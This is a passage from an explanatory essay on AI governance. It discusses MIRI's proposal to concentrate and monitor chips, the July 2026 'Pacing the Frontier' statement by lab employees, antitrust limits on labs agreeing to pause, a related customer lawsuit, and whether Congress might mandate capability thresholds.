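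The second objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that gathers chips into monitored sites and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They also propose limiting the authorities' powers and sharing control among several countries.

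This answer is more convincing if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away, or impossible, will see little reason to accept the surveillance when the alternative is ordinary commercial AI. Even someone who expects it soon might worry about a council led by the American and Chinese governments, since neither would want to give up such powers later.

Companies that already have the best models could benefit too, because a ban on large new training runs that leaves existing models in use would prevent newcomers from training rivals. Critics therefore often suspect large AI companies of supporting regulation to keep out competitors. *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), whose author signed a July 2026 statement on slowing AI development, replies that the other signatories O'Callahan knows are sincere. They may well be, but a rule can protect established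 companies even if its supporters didn't intend it to.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", is much more modest than MIRI's proposal. In it, employees of the leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause but are concerned about how the technology is advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

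akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on July 28, the day the statement appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of its co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

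The signatories agree that no lab or country can easily slow down alone, the same worry about ceding the frontier that comes up in the debate on hiring. They agree on much less beyond that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the comments some of them left. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would rather the labs designed the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

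The statement matters for displacement mainly because senior researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it. If they would accept a limit that applied to everyone, they might be less inclined to look for ways around it than the stem cell scientists were, most of whom opposed the funding policy. But signing a request for tools doesn't commit them to accepting whatever limit those tools enforce. The researchers most eager to keep going probably didn't sign, and they would be the easiest to recruit for a developer the limit didn't cover.

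### Whether labs may agree to pause

Schulman's preference for a voluntary arrangement runs into American antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without asking whether they had a good reason. An agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models looks a lot like one. It makes little difference whether the labs agree to limit training runs, chips or releases. (An agreement not to recruit each other's staff has its own legal problems, as the Silicon Valley companies discovered.)

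Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one lab's failure still restricts the others.
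- If the labs sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is highest.

Features such as firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for leaving would make a pause work, but they are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A court might treat the danger from AI as a special case, but a lab's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

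Customers soon sued over public statements that fell far short of a formal agreement. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination.

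An essay and three favorable replies fall far short of a binding contract, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show any agreement. The suit could still make executives more careful about what they say to each other. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The law therefore permits the kind of restraint that causes the most displacement. A lab may cut its own hiring while every competitor keeps recruiting, but it takes a legal risk if it first asks its competitors to do the same. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) recounts Altman's reply that the labs needn't wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

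Felstead thinks new guidance from antitrust authorities would help, but a statute would be cleanest. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed certain capability thresholds, companies that obeyed wouldn't be conspiring. A statute could also cover developers that would never join a voluntary pact, which would remove much of the domestic displacement of researchers.

Felstead considers a statute the least likely solution in the near term. Some members of Congress are sympathetic, and Gottheimer (2026) called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*. But President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That objection to a national law is reasonable,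 because Chinese developers could keep hiring and training. It is much weaker against an agreement that also binds China, provided each side can check what the other is doing.
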